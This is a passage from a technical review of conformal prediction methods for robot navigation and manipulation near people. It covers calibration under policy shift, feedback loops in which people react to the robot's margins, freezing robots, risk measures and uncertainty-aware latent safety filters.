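Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues proposed the standard remedy, weighted conformal prediction, in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). Ordinary conformal prediction relies on the new error being equally likely to take any rank among the calibration errors. To see what replaces this after a shift, mix the new case in with the $n$ calibration cases and ask which of them is the new one. Let $p$ be the probability density of a case under the old policy and $q$ its density under the new one. The density for case $i$ being new and all the others old is

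$$q(z_i)\prod_{j\neq i}p(z_j)=\frac{q(z_i)}{p(z_i)}\prod_{j}p(z_j).$$

The product on the right is the same for every $i$, so the chance that case $i$ is the new one is proportional to $q(z_i)/p(z_i)$. Each case consists of what the robot knows beforehand, $x$, and the outcome, $y$. If people still respond to $x$ as they did before, the probabilities of $y$ cancel and leave the weight $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$. Calibration case $i$ then gets the share

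$$\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j)+w(x)},$$

where $w(x)$ is the weight of the new case. The threshold is the smallest error at which the shares, added up from the smallest error, reach the target coverage. Since nobody knows the new case's error yet, the method treats it as infinite. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows that the weights restore coverage if the ratio is known.

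In the example, a fast encounter has a weight of 9 and a slow one a weight of 1/9. With 100 calibration cases, ten of them fast, the threshold for a new fast encounter is the largest of the ten fast errors. With 50 cases, five of them fast, the new encounter carries 15% of the total weight. That exceeds the acceptable miss rate of 10%, so the method can only return the set of all possible outcomes.

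Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, apply this to world models. They write $x$ as a situation $s$ and an action $a$, which splits the weight into two factors:

$$w(s,a)=\frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}.$$

The right-hand factor compares how often the two policies choose the action in that situation, which developers can calculate if both policies are programs. The left-hand factor compares how often the robot gets into the situation at all. This is harder to know because the robot's behaviour affects which situations it gets into. A faster robot, for example, will more often end up close behind somebody.

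Mittal and Gupta estimate the whole ratio with a classifier trained to tell whether a case came from the old policy or the new one. With equal numbers of each, a case to which the classifier gives a 90% chance of being new has a weight of $0.9/0.1=9$. This requires examples of what the robot encounters under the new policy, but not of how the encounters turn out. Errors in the weights can lower coverage by at most the total variation distance between the real new distribution and the one the weights imply. (That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two give to any event.)

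They tested the method on a released world model that predicts features of a robot arm's next camera image. Their data were 192 recorded steps of picking, pushing and folding. To create a shift, they drew calibration cases that favoured small movements and test cases that favoured large ones, for which the model's errors were bigger. The target coverage was 90%:

| Distance between old and new distributions | Ordinary coverage | Weighted coverage | Effective sample size |
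|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 25% | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 46% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| 64% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

The correction reduces the effective sample size, shown in the last column. This is $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, which estimates how many equally weighted cases would be as informative. At the strongest shift, a few heavily weighted cases largely determine the threshold, and the 500 cases are only as informative as about 73 equally weighted ones. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) warns that this makes coverage vary more. If the weighted sample behaved like 73 ordinary cases, the true coverage would typically differ from the target by about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for 500. Mittal and Gupta also tried capping the weights at five, which raised the effective sample size to 125. But coverage fell to 83.8%, because the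 capped weights described a milder shift than the real one.

Effective sample size is only a rule of thumb, and strict bounds can be far more pessimistic. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one kind of case has a weight of about 21 and all others have a weight of about 0.99. Because the weights must average to 1, fewer than one case in a thousand can have the larger weight. Yet any bound that scales with the largest weight is as loose as if the whole calibration set were about 21 times smaller.

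The experiment shows that a change of policy can ruin calibration while the model stays the same, but it tests the remedy under favourable conditions. The calibration and test cases came from the same 192 recordings, and the classifier received the same feature that Mittal and Gupta had used to create the shift. A classifier given images of a crowded corridor would have to detect the change from the images. The guarantee also covers only one step at a time. Over a longer sequence the ratios multiply, so if the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of ten actions, the sequence has a weight of 1,024.

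The recordings contained no people, and people could violate the method's assumptions in several ways. If the old data contain no examples of a situation, such as driving fast past a wheelchair, there are no errors to weight. Weighting also can't remove confounding from logs in which an operator chose the robot's actions by reading people's faces. Most importantly, the method assumes that people respond to the same situation and action as they did before. Once office workers have learned to push past a cautious robot, the old and new outcome probabilities no longer cancel, and the weights are wrong even if the classifier is perfect.

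Developers may complicate calibration further by using the calibration data to choose the new policy, for instance by picking the fastest one whose margins look acceptable. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reweights the data to adjust for this dependence. It also uses calibration to decide how the robot should behave, whereas earlier weighted methods adapt the prediction sets to an already fixed policy.

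### When people respond to the margin

A planner that uses prediction sets keeps the robot outside them, so changing the margin also changes the robot's policy. The robot takes a different path and people react to it, which changes the errors used to set the margin. Weights alone can't solve this, because computing them requires knowing the new policy, which depends on the margin.

Suppose 90% coverage requires a margin of 0.3 metres plus half the margin the robot currently keeps. A robot that keeps further away might swerve earlier and leave people less sure where it is going. If the robot starts with no margin and recalibrates repeatedly, its margin becomes 0.30, 0.45 and then 0.525 metres, and eventually settles at 0.6, where the margin it keeps equals the margin required. The calibration data then come from the same policy that the robot goes on using, so the ordinary guarantee applies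 again. Researchers call forecasts that change what they predict "performative", and *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies this kind of equilibrium.

As the margin rises towards 0.6 metres, it is always too small for the behaviour it produces. For example, a robot that keeps 0.30 metres needs 0.45. If the robot starts at 2 metres instead, its next margins are 1.30, 0.95 and 0.775 metres, each larger than necessary. Starting wide is therefore safer here, but it makes the robot slower.

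If the slope is 1.2 instead of one half, a margin that starts at zero grows to 0.30, 0.66, 1.09 and then 1.61 metres, and never settles. The slope can also be negative. A robot with a wide margin may pass so far away that people hardly react, which makes them easy to predict. Recalibration then gives a small margin, the robot passes close by, and people jump aside. If the needed margin is 1.32 metres minus 1.2 times the current one, a margin that starts at 0.70 metres changes to 0.48, 0.74 and then 0.43, swinging further from 0.6 each time.

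Three recent methods deal with this loop differently, and all use forecasts that don't take the robot's planned path as an input. An action-conditioned model would account for part of people's reaction, so its errors should depend less on the margin, but none of the three papers tests this.

### Simulating the reaction to each plan

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) alternate between planning and calibration in simulation before the robot moves, in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*. The robot first makes a plan as if its predictions were exact. A simulator then runs several episodes in which people react to that plan, and the prediction errors determine a margin for each future time step. The robot plans again with those margins, and the cycle repeats up to a fixed number of times. To limit swings between plans, the planner also penalises departures from its previous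 plan.

The simulated people follow ORCA, a set of rules by which each agent picks a velocity that avoids collisions with the others. In 100 test cases with ten people, the robot predicted their movements 1.25 seconds ahead in five steps. Coverage in this table is how often a person stayed inside the margin at all five steps, and success means that the robot reached its goal without a collision:

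| Calibration | Coverage | Success | Average time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, on people without a robot | 85% | 99% | 11.35 s |
| Adaptive, during the encounter | 91% | 98% | 11.66 s |
| On simulated reactions to each plan | 93% | 98% | 11.12 s |

Calibrating on reactions to the plan raised coverage without slowing the robot. It didn't make the robot noticeably safer, since a difference of one failure in 100 cases could easily be chance. Huang and colleagues allowed a 5% miss rate at each step, which guarantees only 75% coverage over five steps, and all three methods exceeded that. Ignoring the robot therefore lowered coverage but left it above the guaranteed level.

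Under their theorem, the robot avoids every person at every step with a probability of at least $1-\alpha N T$, where $\alpha$ is the miss rate, $N$ the number of people and $T$ the number of steps. At the tested settings this bound is $1-0.05\times10\times5=-1.5$, which is uninformative because a probability can't be negative. A joint guarantee of 90% would need a miss rate of 0.2%, which requires at least 499 exchangeable errors for each step.

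Huang and colleagues cut each simulated episode into overlapping windows and treat the errors from all people and all windows as exchangeable. This probably overstates the number of exchangeable samples. Windows that start a quarter of a second apart share most of their content, so one unexpected swerve produces a run of large errors. People in the same episode also react to each other, so their errors are related too. If whole episodes are the exchangeable units, two episodes can support a guarantee of at most 67%, and a 95% guarantee requires at least 19.

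In the tests, two episodes gave the same average coverage as 64. Overlapping windows are therefore a reasonable way to find a margin quickly in this simulator, but they don't establish the stated guarantee. The good result may also depend heavily on ORCA controlling the people in both calibration and testing. Huang and colleagues give this as the reason one cycle worked about as well as ten, and they expect to need more cycles with real people, who may not follow ORCA's rules.

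### Repeating the calibration until it settles

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, update the robot's margins between deployments. In each round, the robot runs its current policy in 250 interactions, and they set new margins from its prediction errors. To avoid the problem of overlapping windows, they keep only the largest error from each interaction at each prediction distance, which gives 250 exchangeable scores per distance. This makes the margins wider, but each margin then has to hold for the whole interaction.

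The robot moves only part of the way to each new margin:

$$m_{\text{next}}=(1-\gamma)\,m_{\text{current}}+\gamma\,\hat m,$$

where $\hat m$ is the newly calibrated margin and $\gamma$ is 0.8 or 0.9 in the main experiments. In the example with a slope of −1.2, setting $\gamma=0.8$ turns the growing swings into shrinking ones, and the margins settle at 0.6. It can't help when the slope is 1.2, because a smaller step in the wrong direction is still in the wrong direction.

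Binny and Dixit prove that the process settles if the product of two sensitivities is below 1. One is how much everyone involved changes their behaviour when the margin changes, and the other is how much the calibrated margin changes when that behaviour does. In the examples, this condition corresponds to a slope between −1 and 1. The safety guarantee applies once the process has settled.

Their experiments used simulated vehicles that steer around each other. With two vehicles and an acceptable miss rate of 15%, the rounds went as follows:

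| Round | Misses | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no margin) | – | 42.5% | 57.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0% | 92.0% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 6.5% | 90.5% |
| 3 | 12.3% | 2.5% | 93.5% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |

The margins in round 1 were much too wide because they came from vehicles that had been nearly colliding. The margins in round 2 were somewhat too narrow. By round 4, the vehicle succeeded more often than one calibrated only once with the same total of 1,000 interactions. The vehicle calibrated once succeeded 90.5% of the time and sometimes ended up in a standoff. Near people, however, each round would take 250 real encounters, and at the collision rate in round 2, about 16 of them would end in a collision.

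With three vehicles all using margins, a single calibration failed in the other direction, missing 40% of the time when the target was 10%. Four rounds of calibration reduced this to 11%, or to 7% when Binny and Dixit also retrained the forecaster in each round. Without retraining, the margins began to swing again after the procedure would have stopped. Binny and Dixit conclude that the point where the margins settled is unstable. A small change between two rounds is therefore weak evidence that the process has converged.

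The condition for convergence is also stricter than it looks, because where people choose between distinct reactions, a small change in how many choose each can have a very large effect on the calibrated margin. Binny and Dixit argue instead that the margin moves by no more than behaviour does. A robot's predictions might be wrong by at most 0.2 metres for most people and by 2 metres for those who suddenly turn back. If the share who turn back rises from 9% to 11%, average behaviour shifts by only about 4 centimetres. But the margin for 90% coverage jumps from at most 0.2 metres to 2 metres, because the people who turn back now exceed the 10% of misses allowed.

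### Allowing for the largest possible reaction

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim for safety in every round, including those before the margin settles. The robot starts with a margin wide enough to be safe. After each round it doesn't adopt the newly calibrated margin, $q_j$, but adds an allowance for how differently people might act once the policy changes. The next margin, $r_{j+1}$, has to satisfy

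$$r_{j+1}=q_j+\kappa\,|r_{j+1}-r_j|.$$

The constant $\kappa$ bounds how far a person's path can shift for each metre of change in the margin. It is the product of how much the robot's plan depends on the margin and how much people's paths depend on the plan. When the margin is shrinking, the solution is

$$r_{j+1}=\frac{q_j+\kappa r_j}{1+\kappa}.$$

Suppose the current margin is 2 metres, the recorded errors require only 0.5 metres, and $\kappa$ is 0.25. The robot then adopts a margin of 0.8 metres, because reducing the margin by 1.2 metres could shift people's paths by up to 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3 metres, which is added to the 0.5.

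If $\kappa$ is a true bound below 1 and the planner can find a path, each round meets its safety target with high probability. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the margin settles if $\kappa$ is also below 1/3 and there is enough data. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the earlier example with a slope of one half shows. There, $\kappa=0.5$ gives margins of 2, 1.53, 1.22 and 1.01 metres, which still approach 0.6 but more slowly than with plain recalibration.

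The test used a simulated car and pedestrian, with 1,000 runs per round and a coverage target of 90%. The pedestrian walked at a steady speed and moved away more strongly when the car was close, but the forecaster ignored this reaction. With the allowance, the margin shrank from its wide starting value to about 0.78 and coverage stayed at the target throughout. Without the allowance, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the margin had stabilised. The drop is probably a case of the negative slope, in which a distant car provokes little reaction, so the resulting margin is too small when the car is close.

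In a second test, with simulated drones, the robust method's margin fell from 8 metres to about 1. This test is less informative about safety because every method compared kept all its flights safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute the safe flights to the other drones, which had been trained to avoid collisions.

The results depend on $\kappa$ being a true bound, which is hard to defend for people. The proof requires that a small change in the robot's plan always causes only a small change in the path of the same person with the same intentions. But a person deciding whether to go first through a doorway may wait if the robot approaches at 0.80 metres per second and go if it approaches at 0.79. Their position two seconds later would differ by a couple of metres. An even smaller change in speed could produce the same difference, so no finite $\kappa$ is large enough.

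Even for people who react smoothly, a bound derived step by step becomes very loose. If a deviation can grow by 10% at each step, the bound over 50 steps is about 23 times what it would be without growth. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that their formula grows exponentially with the length of the prediction, and they suggest estimating the sensitivity from the largest change seen in trials. That estimate can't account for reactions that didn't occur in the trials. A limit on how fast people can move is easier to defend, but over several seconds it allows them to be almost anywhere in a room.

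The method also needs a lot of data and space. At its settings, a round needs at least 150 encounters to produce a finite margin. In a narrow corridor, a robot that starts with a very wide margin may have no permitted path past a pedestrian, so it would stand still and learn nothing about how people react when it passes.

### Correcting the margin after each miss

Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about why people's behaviour changes. Gibbs and Candès introduced it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). The robot makes a prediction set, sees whether it contained the outcome, and adjusts the miss rate it uses for the next set:

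$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{miss}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the acceptable miss rate, $\alpha_t$ is the rate used for encounter $t$, and $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. The step size $\gamma$ is different from the smoothing parameter above. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.045, which widens the next set, and a success raises it by 0.005. Nine successes therefore cancel one miss, so $\alpha_t$ stays steady only if one encounter in ten is a miss.

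It can't drift far in either direction. Once $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the set contains every possible outcome and a miss is impossible, and once it exceeds 1, the set is empty and a miss is certain. Adding up the updates over $T$ encounters therefore shows that the overall miss rate differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T},$$

however people behave. Starting from $\alpha_1=0.1$, this is $19/T$. After 380 encounters, the overall miss rate is certain to be at most 15% instead of 10%.

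That guarantee is impressive for so few assumptions, but it protects any particular person only weakly. The robot that sped up starts with a 0.20-metre margin, which covers only 27% of its new encounters. If it misses, the margin grows to 0.45 metres, and after a second miss it grows to 0.90 metres, which covers about 91%. If the next nine encounters go well, the rule shrinks the margin back to 0.45 metres, so the person after them gets a margin that covers only about half of encounters. A smaller step size reduces these swings but delays the correction. With $\gamma=0.005$, the robot would need at least 20 misses to reach the right margin.

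A robot could even meet the long-run target by treating the whole corridor as occupied for nine out of every ten people and ignoring the tenth. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) also object in *When Environments Shift* that a guarantee about the average over time doesn't ensure safety at each moment. They instead generate synthetic calibration data to match something the robot can observe, such as traffic density, then enlarge the prediction sets to allow for the generator's errors. This method kept coverage at its 90% target in ten simulated environments. But the changes in those tests came from outside the robot, and they leave shifts caused by the robot's own behaviour to future work.

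Huang and colleagues criticise the adaptive method for needing a long warm-up among people. In their tests with ten people, its coverage was still 91%, close to the 93% of their own method. It did worse with five people, which gave it fewer errors to learn from. When the robot replanned at every step, the adaptive method had the highest coverage, 96%, but the robot took an average of 12.95 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 11.33 seconds using Huang and colleagues' method.

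*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by bounding the error over shorter periods. Gibbs and Candès's original short-period bound applied only if the size of the shift was known in advance, the data followed a particular statistical model and the forecaster was never retrained. The later version removes all three conditions. The method still can't adjust to a change until the robot has observed outcomes, so it can't protect the person whose unexpected reaction reveals that change. It is also limited to effects the robot can observe soon afterwards. A robot can detect within seconds whether a pedestrian left the predicted region, but it may never detect that it frightened them.

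### People who remember the robot

Encounters with people who remember the robot aren't exchangeable even if its policy never changes, because a worker's fiftieth meeting with it may differ from the first.

Memory can make a margin look settled when it isn't. Suppose the margin a robot needs is

$$0.3+0.5m+0.4h$$

metres, where $m$ is the margin it keeps now and $h$ is the margin that people have come to expect. Perhaps they have learned that a robot with a wide margin always gives way, and they cut across its path more freely. In the first week $h$ is zero, and repeated calibration settles at 0.6 metres. Once people are used to 0.6, the settled margin is 1.08, and once they are used to that, it is 1.46. If the developers keep recalibrating, it approaches 3 metres. The process converges nicely each time, and a test at the end of the first week would find nothing wrong.

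None of the methods above fully deals with this. Weighted conformal prediction assumes that people's responses stay the same. Huang and colleagues' simulated people don't remember earlier episodes, and in Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' formula a pedestrian's next movement depends only on the current encounter. If people have already adapted when the calibration data are collected, repeated calibration can be right for that week, but it gives no warning of the next change. Adaptive conformal inference would follow the drift from 0.6 to 3 metres, but it would always lag by a few misses. Following the drift may also be undesirable, because the robot's growing caution teaches people to cut in.

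One possible remedy is to include a person's earlier encounters with the robot in the model's input. The model could then distinguish a worker who has met the robot fifty times from one in the same corridor who has never met it, which makes the assumption of unchanged responses more plausible. However, the robot would have to recognise individuals and keep records of them, which many people would object to. There would also be no data on how people respond after many encounters with a new policy until it had been running for weeks.

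A thousand encounters with 20 office workers can't support a coverage guarantee above about 95% for a new colleague, because the limit depends on the number of people, not the number of encounters. Developers could at least report coverage separately for first, tenth and fiftieth encounters. They could also introduce a new policy on one floor of a building some weeks before the others, so that they have calibration data from people who are used to it by the time everyone else has adapted. This would work only if people on different floors learn in similar ways.

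## How should a robot act when it is unsure how a person will be affected?

A robot can act on a prediction set by keeping its path outside it. In model predictive control, the planner searches for the cheapest sequence of actions that satisfies

$$\lVert p^R_\tau - \hat p_\tau \rVert \;\ge\; r_R + r_P + m_\tau$$

at every future step $\tau$. Here $p^R_\tau$ is the robot's planned position, $\hat p_\tau$ is the person's predicted position, $r_R$ and $r_P$ are the radii of their bodies, and $m_\tau$ is the margin. The rule is simple, but in a small space it may leave the robot with no permitted path.

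### Margins and the freezing robot

Suppose a person stands in the middle of a corridor 2.4 metres wide, and the person and the robot each have a radius of 0.3 metres. If the robot drives right against the wall, it passes the person with a gap of 0.30 metres. It can therefore pass with the 0.20-metre margin from mostly slow driving, but it has to stop with any margin above 0.30 metres, including the 0.89 metres it needs after the developers speed it up.

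In *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), Trautman and Krause describe the freezing robot problem, in which the surroundings become so complicated that the planner judges every path ahead to be unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. They argued that uncertainty about each person has little to do with the problem, so a more accurate forecast with a smaller safety margin would not solve it. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) gives the example of people walking shoulder to shoulder. Two people side by side in a corridor would leave no gap wide enough for the robot, even if it knew exactly where each of them was going and used no margin at all. People usually make room, but a forecast that ignores how they respond to the robot leaves this out.

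Cooperation can also solve the problem of the wide margin. If the person in the corridor steps aside by 0.59 metres, the distance between centres becomes 1.49 metres and the robot can pass. To include such reactions, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, forecast everyone's path together with the robot's:

$$p(f^R, f^1, \dots, f^n \mid z) \;\propto\; \psi(f^R, f^1, \dots, f^n)\prod_{i} p(f^i \mid z).$$

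Each $p(f^i \mid z)$ is a forecast of one path given the observations $z$, and the product includes the robot's path. The function $\psi$ is the product of a factor $1-\alpha e^{-d/(2h^2)}$ for every pair of paths at every moment, where $d$ is the distance between them, $h$ sets how far apart people like to keep, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly they avoid each other. The factor falls to $1-\alpha$ where two paths meet, so combinations in which everybody makes some room become more probable. The robot then follows its own path in the most probable combination.

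Researchers tested the cooperation model in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, in 488 runs among diners who were not following a script. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. With the cooperation model, 19% of runs were unsafe, compared with 63% without it. A much simpler planner that just slowed down for people was always safe, but couldn't get through crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre.

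The comparison somewhat favors the cooperation model because more of its runs took place when the cafeteria was quiet. If it had faced the same crowd densities as the other planner and failed at the same rate at each density, its overall failure rate would have been about 32% instead of 19%. That is still half the other planner's rate, and it is based on runs among real people. Some of the other planner's failures also came from creeping along the walls, which the robot couldn't do precisely.

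### When people don't make room

A robot using the joint forecast chooses people's paths along with its own, so it plans for the most probable form of cooperation and has no plan for someone who doesn't cooperate. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) measured how much the robot and the people each did to avoid the other in tests at two sites. The robot did significantly more than the people at both, and at one site people were on average "not even minimally cooperative". Forecasters that assumed cooperation brought little or no improvement. The paper suggests that people may have found the small robot at that site easier to ignore than the massive one at the other.

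A robot can also appear to navigate well because people keep out of its way. In the simulations of *Responsibility and Engagement* (2025), a robot that never gave way left about 99% of the collision avoidance to the simulated people, while one that followed a standard model of pedestrian behaviour did about a third of it. Assuming that people won't cooperate doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Frozone* (2020) steers a robot away early from places where it might freeze, but concedes that freezing can't be eliminated without people's help.

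*Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) therefore predicts which pedestrians will cooperate, and tests this in simulated crowds where some people ignore the robot. A robot can also delay committing. If it is moving at 1 metre per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, it needs half a metre to stop. It can approach the person in the corridor, watch whether they move, and still stop in time if they don't. Thumm and colleagues' safety shield similarly approves a movement only if the robot can follow it with a safe stop.

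### Planning first, then checking

*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to crowds. Its planner treats the margins as penalties instead of strict limits, so it always returns a plan, though the plan may enter a prediction set. A separate check then compares the whole plan with the margins. If the plan fails, the robot looks for an alternative that passes, such as slowing down or braking while turning. If nothing passes, it brakes and records that it could not certify any action.

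The margins come from an adaptive conformal update with an extra term that reacts to accumulated misses. They depend on the combined error for everyone nearby, which is the square root of the sum of squared errors. If each person's forecast is wrong by 0.2 metres, the combined error is 0.4 metres for four people and 0.69 metres for twelve. Each person gets the full margin, so the margin around each person grows with the crowd even when the individual forecasts are no worse.

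Guo and colleagues prove that the share of time steps on which the robot comes too close to someone is at most

$$\delta + r_T + (\text{share of steps with an untracked person or no certified action}),$$

where $\delta$ is the chosen miss rate and $r_T$ is an allowance for the first $T$ steps. The last term matters most in a dense crowd. If the robot can't certify any action on a fifth of its steps, the bound rises by 20 percentage points. The allowance also shrinks very slowly, roughly as $1/\log T$, so halving it means going from a thousand steps to a million.

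In simulated crowds of 4, 8 or 12 people in a 10-metre square, a robot using CoCoNav reached its goal in at least 80% of runs in every setting and collided in at most 10%. A robot using an earlier planner, which treated conformal sets as strict limits, almost stopped moving. With eight people walking towards it, that robot took 102 seconds on average, compared with 39 for CoCoNav, and never reached its goal within the time limit.

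These results are good evidence that checking a plan afterwards reduces freezing, but much weaker evidence of safety. Each setting had ten runs, so even zero collisions would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26%. In a second experiment with eight people walking in random directions, CoCoNav collided in 20% of runs instead of the 10% in the main results. Its success rate was 100% both times, so a run could count as a success even if the robot hit someone. Guo and colleagues also ran the system on a real four-legged robot, but report no figures for those runs.

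### What to do about a 1% chance of serious injury

CoCoNav bounds how often the robot comes too close, so brushing someone's sleeve counts the same as knocking them over. A robot that could injure people also needs a rule for weighing how bad an outcome is against how likely it is.

Suppose a robot can pass an unsteady patient now, with a 1% chance of causing a serious injury, or wait for five seconds. Let each second of delay cost 1 and an injury cost 400 (invented figures):

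| | Pass now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 4 | 5 |
| Chance of serious injury | 1% | 0% |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of outcomes | 80 | 5 |

A robot that minimises expected cost passes, but it would wait if the designers had set the cost of an injury above 500. The decision therefore depends on a number that is very hard to justify.

A chance constraint limits the probability of harm, and the robot picks the fastest action within that limit. This avoids having to assign a numerical penalty to injury. The robot might pass if the limit is 5% but wait if it is 0.1%. However, the constraint treats a 1% chance of a bruise the same as a 1% chance of a broken hip unless the designer sets separate limits by severity.

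Worst-tail risk, or conditional value at risk, is the average loss over the worst outcomes. The worst 5% of outcomes here are the 1% with an injury and 4% with no loss, so the worst-tail risk is $0.01 \times 400 / 0.05 = 80$. This measure weights the injury 20 times as heavily as expected loss does, so the robot waits. It accounts for both severity and probability, but the designers still have to choose the size of the tail and the loss assigned to each outcome.

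A limit on injury risk that seems strict for one encounter can be far too loose for a robot that has many each day. With 200 encounters a day, a 1% risk of serious injury in each means two serious injuries a day on average, and a 5% limit would permit ten.

All three criteria also need a correct probability. A planner that estimates the worst outcomes from 20 sampled futures will usually miss an injury that has a 1% chance of happening, and will estimate that even the worst outcomes are harmless. If four models predict a 0% chance of injury and a fifth predicts 5%, a cautious robot could use the 5% instead of the 1% average. It could also treat the disagreement between the models as a danger.

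### Treating unfamiliar predictions as unsafe

Latent safety filters can do this for robots that work from camera images. The world model compresses each image into a list of numbers, the latent state $z$, and a classifier $\ell(z)$ gives a negative value to states that look like failures. The filter then learns the value

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted state after action $a$. This is the lowest value of $\ell$ that the robot would reach if it acted as safely as possible from now on, so a negative $V$ means that failure is unavoidable. If a planned action leads to a state with too low a value, the filter replaces it with the safest available action.

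The filter inherits the world model's errors. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car whose world model had no training examples of it entering a forbidden area. When a rollout took the car into that area, the model predicted that it would suddenly reappear somewhere safe. They therefore add the model's epistemic uncertainty $u$ to the state and replace the classifier with

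$$\min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. If $u$ exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$, the result is negative and the state counts as a failure, however safe the predicted scene looks. The uncertainty comes from an ensemble, after subtracting the part that each model attributes to noise. Conformal calibration sets $\epsilon$ using familiar recordings. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but it can't guarantee that unfamiliar ones will exceed the threshold.

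Seo and colleagues tested several filters in 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block out of a stack of three:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The filter in the last row also penalised random variation, and left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished. The problem would probably be worse near people, because even familiar people vary a lot. But leaving out random variation also has a drawback. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their filter uses the expected safety violation instead of the worst case, so a well-understood 1% chance of a fall might not trigger it.

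### Adapting to errors the robot observes

The models in an ensemble can agree and still be wrong, as Khan and Šiljak found on a slippery floor. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) found the same problem with Seo and colleagues' filter. When a simulated car entered a zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training, the models' disagreement hardly changed and the car crashed.

Cao and Bansal's filter measures the distance between the latent state the model predicts and the one the encoder infers from the next image. An adaptive conformal update turns recent distances into a radius around the next prediction, up to a fixed maximum. The filter then searches inside that radius for the state with the lowest $V$ and bases its decision on that value. In the slippery zone, the errors grew, the radius widened, and the filter steered the car away in time.

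They also replayed recorded actions 480 times on a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images were out of date, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other filters. In a simulated task with changed conditions, Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures but often stalled, because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar.

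The formal guarantee is weak. At the hardware settings, the theorem guarantees only that, with 75% probability, the error exceeds the radius on no more than about 56% of the 150 steps in a ten-second run. Like other adaptive conformal methods, the filter also responds only after an error, so it might protect a patient who leans more heavily on the robot over several seconds, but not one whose knees suddenly give way.

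### How many safe actions does a filter refuse?

A safety filter can avoid every failure by rejecting every action. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) compared three filters, each set to accept about 2% of dangerous actions. A planner steered a ball through a simulated maze containing a block visible only in the camera images. One filter used the world model's ordinary latent state, another used the latent state of a world model also trained with safety labels, and the third had its own encoder trained only on safety labels.

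| Filter's input | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary latent state | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Latent state trained with safety labels too | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 48% of all runs ended with the ball touching a wall or the block.

The ordinary latent state no longer encoded the block's position. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes in which moving the block changed an action from safe to dangerous, and the filter classified both scenes in every pair the same way. If a latent state doesn't distinguish a patient standing firmly from one whose legs are shaking, the filter has to let the robot help both or neither, whatever its threshold. The 2% target hid the problem because most hazards were walls, which the filter could avoid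 using the ball's position.

None of these three studies measured effects on people. In the closest test, a human operator controlled Seo and colleagues' robot to play the block-stacking game Jenga while the filter corrected dangerous moves. The operator chose the actions, so the model had no human reaction to predict.

### Asking and waiting

A robot that is unsure can also ask. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) built a system that lets a robot arm choose between acting, asking a question and requesting a correction. Its policy proposes ten sequences of actions, and a world model predicts the camera images each would produce. A vision-language model describes these outcomes in words and estimates how likely each one is to be what the user wants, with "none of the above" as a further option. Conformal calibration turns these probabilities into a prediction set meant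 to contain all the correct options 85% of the time.

If the set contains only one action, the robot carries it out. If it contains several, the robot asks which one to take. For example, if it is told to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side", it should ask whether that means left or right. If the set contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take control and learns from the correction.

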